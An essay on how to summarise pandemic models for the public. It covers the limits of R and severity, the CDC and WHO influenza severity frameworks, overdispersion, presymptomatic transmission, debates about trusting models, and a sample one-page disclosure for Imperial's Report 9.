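*Interpreting Models of Coronavirus Spread*, a post by a non-specialist on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, varied R0 in an interactive model on the New York Times website. Raising R0 from 2.3 to 2.8 increased projected US deaths from 43,500 to 1.1 million under a strict policy, and from 676,000 to 1.8 million under a modest one. This showed that R0 matters most when measures are nearly strong enough to stop the epidemic. Assuming a stronger effect of warm weather made the results even more sensitive to R0, so R0 and severity alone were not quite enough to understand the model.

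### Frameworks that plot spread against severity

Health agencies had adopted a version of the proposal before COVID-19. In 2007 the CDC ranked influenza pandemics with an index that assumed 30% of Americans would fall ill and relied on the case fatality rate. The 2009 swine flu pandemic showed that early estimates of this rate can be unreliable. In the first weeks, confirmed cases suggested a rate of 0.3%, about ten times the later estimate, because doctors were more likely to test severely ill patients. According to *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017), the CDC replaced the index with the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which uses several measures of both spread and severity.

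*Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) describes an early assessment in which officials decide only whether spread and severity are each in the lower or upper part of their historical range. The dividing lines are an R0 of about 1.8 for spread and a case fatality rate of 1% for severity. The severity line is deliberately set at ten times the midpoint of the scale used later, to allow for the bias seen in 2009. The two decisions place the pandemic in one of four quadrants. High spread with low severity, for example, might call for preparing for school and workplace absences more than for extra intensive care.

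When better data arrive, officials score spread from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 7, taking the median of the available measures. The 2009 pandemic scored as follows:

| Group | Spread (1–5) | Severity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3 | 2 |
| Under 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Over 65 | 2 | 4 |

The overall score does not describe children, who often caught the virus but rarely died of it, or older people, who caught it less often but died of it more often. Scoring age groups separately fixes this with little extra work.

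The scales also have a ceiling. COVID-19 would get the top score on both if its R0 were 2.4, as in Report 9, its IFR were 0.9%, and two-thirds of infected people had symptoms. A disease that spread twice as easily and killed ten times the proportion of people it infected would get the same scores. That is tolerable in a tool for influenza but would be a serious flaw in a general public measure.

The framework is still an influenza tool. CDC's *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)* describes using it once a new influenza A virus is spreading steadily between people.

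WHO has a counterpart called PISA (pandemic influenza severity assessment). According to WHO's *Frequently asked questions on PISA*, it launched in March 2017 and has four indicators: transmissibility, seriousness of disease, morbidity and mortality, and impact on healthcare capacity. Countries also use it in ordinary flu seasons so that their staff have practice before a pandemic. WHO updated it in 2024 to reflect lessons from COVID-19, including the need to monitor hospital capacity, according to *PISA*, a report from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

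PISA compares current activity with past years. For Singapore, for example, *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework* (Pung and Lee, 2019) set alert levels at the 70th and 90th percentiles of the previous two years' data. This makes the assessment easy to check, but an ordinary season could look severe after two unusually quiet years.

### Publishing R in Britain and the United States

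The British government began publishing R in May 2020 and stopped giving a figure for the whole UK in spring 2021. *The R value and growth rate* (2022), from the UK Health Security Agency, gives the last estimate for England as 1.0 to 1.2 on 23 December 2022. *UK Covid modelling data to stop being published* (ITV News, 2022) reports that the head of the modelling review group said R had been "a useful and simple indicator" during the pandemic, and pointed to the arrival of vaccines and treatments to explain why publication was ending. So the agency did not drop R on the grounds that it was misleading.

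The CDC still publishes trends based on R for COVID-19, influenza and RSV, a common respiratory virus. It estimates a distribution of possible R values from emergency department visits and reports a category instead of a single number. The CDC classes infections as "growing" if the probability that R is above 1 is more than 90%, and "likely growing" if it is 75% to 90%. In June 2026 it added estimates for local hospital areas, as CDC's *Behind the Model* explains.

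Categories discourage people from reading meaning into a change in the reproduction number from 1.1 to 1.2. But "not changing" covers every probability of growth from 25% to 75%, so it includes places where the data can't show whether infections are rising quickly or falling quickly. "Uncertain" would be a better label for those places. CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* warns that the categories show only direction, and displays the share of emergency visits alongside them.

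### What the average leaves out

Most objections to R can be met fairly simply by publishing one more number alongside it. For instance, R doesn't show how many people have the disease, and UKHSA points out that an R of 1 with 100,000 people infected is very different from an R of 1 with 1,000. Britain could report both R and the number of people infected because the Office for National Statistics ran an infection survey.

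R also doesn't show how fast an epidemic grows, which the growth rate measures directly. The CDC assumes average generation times of 2.9 days for COVID-19 and 8.4 days for RSV, so with an R of 1.2, infections would double in about 11 days for COVID-19 and 32 days for RSV.

The delay in estimating R is harder to avoid. The British estimates described transmission from two to three weeks earlier. If infections are growing by 4% a day, they more than double in three weeks. Surveys of people's contacts lag by only about a week, but they rely on people's own reports of their behaviour. A published R should at least include the date of the infections it describes.

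Estimates of R can also differ because researchers define it differently. Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, distinguish the instantaneous reproduction number, which describes transmission on a given day, from the case reproduction number, which counts the infections eventually caused by people who caught the virus that day. Suppose each person causes half their infections three days after catching the virus and half after seven days, and a lockdown cuts the instantaneous number overnight from 3 to 0.6. Someone infected two days before lockdown infects others only during it, so the case reproduction number for the day they were infected is already 0.6. Whether R fell below 1 before lockdown can therefore depend on the definition alone. Vegvari and colleagues recommend reporting the data and time window behind each estimate, and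 the definition should be reported too.

### When one average hides several epidemics

A national R can fall below 1 while a dangerous outbreak grows. Suppose there are 10,000 current infections in the community, where R is 0.8, and 1,000 in care homes, where R is 1.5, with no spread between the two. The combined R is 0.86. Five generations later, about 3,300 infections remain in the community and there are 7,600 in care homes. The combined R has risen to 1.29, although nobody has changed their behaviour. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* (Thompson, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2020) calls for data on infections within and between such groups.

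Separate estimates are limited because each relies on fewer cases. Vegvari and colleagues suggest using new cases per person, hospital admissions and spare hospital capacity instead of R when an epidemic has broken into small local outbreaks.

Averages also hide superspreading, in which a few people cause most infections. *Fast Response to Superspreading* illustrates this with two groups of ten infected people, both with an R of 1. In the first group, each person infects one other person. In the second, one person infects ten and the rest infect no one.

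Discussion centred on the reproduction number, R, and severity omits the dispersion parameter, k. If the number of people each case infects follows a negative binomial distribution, its variance is R + R²/k, so a lower k means more uneven spread. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.2, for an R0 of 2.5. At that value, about 10% of infected people cause 80% of transmission.

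The chance that a case infects nobody is (1 + R0/k)^(−k), which is 72% when R0 is 2.5 and k is 0.1. With the same values, an outbreak starting from one case has about an 86% chance of dying out by itself, compared with 11% if everyone is equally infectious and the number each person infects varies only by chance. A health ministry that saw several imported outbreaks die out might therefore wrongly conclude that R0 was low.

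In an epidemic with many thousands of cases, these differences largely average out, and R is a reasonable guide to the total. But k still matters for choosing measures. Report 9 predicted that stopping mass gatherings would have little impact. The philosopher Northcott (2022), in *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad*, thinks this prediction was probably wrong because large events seem to have caused a disproportionate share of COVID-19 infections.

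Estimates of R0 also vary by place, though people often treat it as a property of the virus. Claire Donnat and Susan Holmes, statisticians at Stanford, used data from February and March 2020 to estimate an R0 of 4.1 to 5.1 for New York and 0.9 to 1.5 for Hong Kong. Some of that difference probably reflects precautions Hong Kong had already taken, which R0 by definition excludes. Even so, a Wuhan estimate is a weak basis for a British projection, and anyone who publishes an R0 should state where and when it was estimated.

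### Spread before symptoms

Two diseases with the same R0 and IFR may not be equally easy to control. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), including Neil Ferguson, examined two simple measures: isolating people with symptoms, and tracing and quarantining their contacts. They found that success depends on the share of transmission that happens before or without symptoms, as well as on R0 and the generation time. They concluded that these measures would control SARS and smallpox more easily than HIV or pandemic influenza.

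If θ is that share, and isolation prevents a fraction ε of the transmission that would occur after symptoms begin, then

R = R0 × [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)]

Suppose R0 is 2.5, θ is the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms, and isolation prevents 75% of the rest. If θ is 10%, R falls to 0.81 and the outbreak ends, but if θ is 50%, R is 1.56 and the outbreak keeps growing. Even perfect isolation leaves R at θ × R0, so isolating people with symptoms can't control an outbreak by itself if θ is above 1/R0, which is 40% in this example.

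The share of transmission that occurs before symptoms appear would be a good number to discuss publicly alongside the reproduction number and severity, since it would help people judge whether staying at home when ill is likely to be enough. Fraser and colleagues recommended estimating it early by contact tracing. Foot-and-mouth researchers disagreed about essentially the same quantity when they tried to measure whether cattle spread the virus before showing signs.

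### The effects and costs of measures

Thompson and colleagues give a formula that connects R to policy:

R(t) = (1 − i) × (1 − p) × R0

Here, i is the share of people who are immune and p is the proportion by which all measures together reduce transmission. If R0 is 3 and 10% of people are immune, p must be at least 63% to bring R down to 1. This gives the public a clear target but doesn't show which measures would reach it.

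That information is in the inputs for behaviour, which include two of the three inputs that most influenced CovidSim's projected deaths under suppression. A debate about only R0 and the IFR would not have covered either of them.

A government can partly address this by publishing an estimated effect on R, with a range, for every measure. These estimates would be much less certain than the estimate of R itself, because governments often introduce several measures together. But that uncertainty is relevant to the decision, and leaving out the estimates would hide it.

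The social and financial effects of a policy need separate estimates. Two policies might both lower R from 1.2 to 0.9, one by closing schools and the other by speeding up contact tracing, with very different consequences for children and public spending. People who agree on R and the IFR may still disagree about whether the deaths prevented justify closing schools for a month. Riley, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2015) write in *Early Characterization of the Severity and Transmissibility of Pandemic Influenza* that both spread and individual severity will determine key decisions about intervention. That seems right for the earlier question of whether to consider drastic measures at all.

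Severity can also depend on policy. Northcott points out that if hospitals were as overwhelmed as Report 9 projected, the IFR would probably be well above 1%. An IFR of 2% would have meant over a million deaths. A summary should therefore make clear whether its IFR assumes that patients can get treatment.

### Philosophers and modellers on what to trust

Northcott objects more broadly to using one model in many places. He argues that a formula for gravity works for any moon, but no single formula predicts the path of a toy moon carried by a child, who may get bored or be called away. He thinks epidemics are more like the toy moon, because compliance, border controls and even R vary between places and over time. Adding more inputs to a model like CovidSim would not help if the relationships between them keep changing.

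His example of good modelling is a December 2020 study of the Alpha variant in England by Erik Volz and colleagues, including Ferguson. Five separate analyses all showed that Alpha was more transmissible, raising R by 0.4 to 0.7. The team also tested whether Alpha only seemed to spread better because it had a shorter incubation period. If so, Alpha cases should have fallen faster than others wherever R was below 1, but they did not.

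This supports using R when researchers measure it locally and don't assume it will stay constant. But Northcott goes too far in concluding that CovidSim's advice "carries no epistemic weight at all". Most of the relationships he distrusts have no effect on the projection of about half a million deaths. He also treats a doubling in expected intensive care demand as a doubling in deaths under mitigation, but Report 9's death totals left out the effect of full hospitals. His criticism is stronger for the detailed suppression results.

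Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argued in 2020 that leaders who restrict basic liberties have a moral duty to justify it with good enough evidence, and that governments imposing lockdowns had not met this duty. According to Northcott, they later argued that Report 9's model had greatly overestimated deaths and intensive care use in Sweden and Florida. In *Were Lockdowns Justified?* (2021), Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White disputed the factual basis of the charge against governments, including its claims about fatality rates and model projections.

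Waiting for better evidence before acting is also risky, because infections can grow quickly. At the fastest point in Britain, they doubled every 3.3 days, a rate that produces about 19-fold growth in two weeks. This weakens the case against acting in March 2020. Leaders should still publish their reasons and review the restrictions as data arrive, and regular estimates of R and the IFR make that review easier for outsiders to follow.

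In their 2020 manifesto, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, Andrea Saltelli and 21 co-authors call on modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, be open about the interests and values that shape a model, consider the harm that numbers can cause, and admit what they don't know. These rules also apply to a summary that gives only R and severity, because an R of 1.1 can seem as falsely precise as a projected death toll.

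Other modellers defend scenarios and ranges as the main product. In *Wrong but Useful*, Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) argue that epidemic models often serve to work out the consequences of assumptions, because people are bad at doing this by intuition. In May 2020 they named three uncertain inputs that particularly limited predictions about COVID-19: how well infection protects people from reinfection, how much people with few or no symptoms transmit, and how often people meet. They did not list the fatality rate. R partly reflects the last two inputs but can't separate them, and it doesn't measure how long immunity will last.

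Holmdahl and Buckee also warn that a published interval usually covers only one kind of uncertainty.

### How people respond to stated uncertainty

Officials sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the true number could be higher or lower reduced it more.

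Projections may be harder to communicate, because the public can see when they turn out wrong. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports survey experiments on COVID-19 models with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down uncertainty could raise support in the short term, but later reversals in the projections could cancel the gain or reduce trust. The results of both studies support giving a numerical range from the start, though the participants were members of the public, not the officials who make the decisions.

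### A one-page disclosure

A short disclosure could give outsiders most of what they need without listing 940 inputs. The example below describes Report 9's strictest suppression scenario. It draws on Holmdahl and Buckee's five questions for readers of models, which cover a model's purpose, assumptions, uncertainty, data and setting. It also includes the quantities that R and severity leave out. The last two rows show how later findings could be added.

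| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Projection | 8,700 deaths in Great Britain over two years; 5,600 to 12,000 if R0 is between 2.0 and 2.6 |
| Purpose | Comparing policies, not forecasting the number of deaths |
| Policy | Case isolation and household quarantine throughout; distancing and school closure start at 60 new intensive care cases a week and stop at 15 |
| R0 | 2.4, estimated from early cases in Wuhan |
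| Generation time | 6.5 days, assumed |
| IFR | 0.9% (0.4% to 1.4%), from Chinese data adjusted for Britain; assumes that patients can get hospital care |
| Spread by people without enough symptoms to isolate | At least 25%, implied by assumptions about symptoms and infectiousness |
| People infected now | Unknown; inferred from deaths up to 14 March 2020 |
| Effects of measures | Distancing cuts community contacts by 75%; 70% of cases isolate; 50% of households comply with quarantine; all assumed |
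| Costs of measures | Not estimated |
| Left out | Care home outbreaks; voluntary changes in behaviour |
| What would change the advice | Deaths under suppression approaching the 250,000 projected for the best mitigation package |
| When to revise | If deaths or intensive care cases grow faster than the model projects |
| Added 25 March 2020 | An R0 of 2.8 fits recent British data better |
| Added 2021 | Varying 19 inputs together gives an average of nearly 19,000 deaths, with a small chance of 44,000 to 52,000 |
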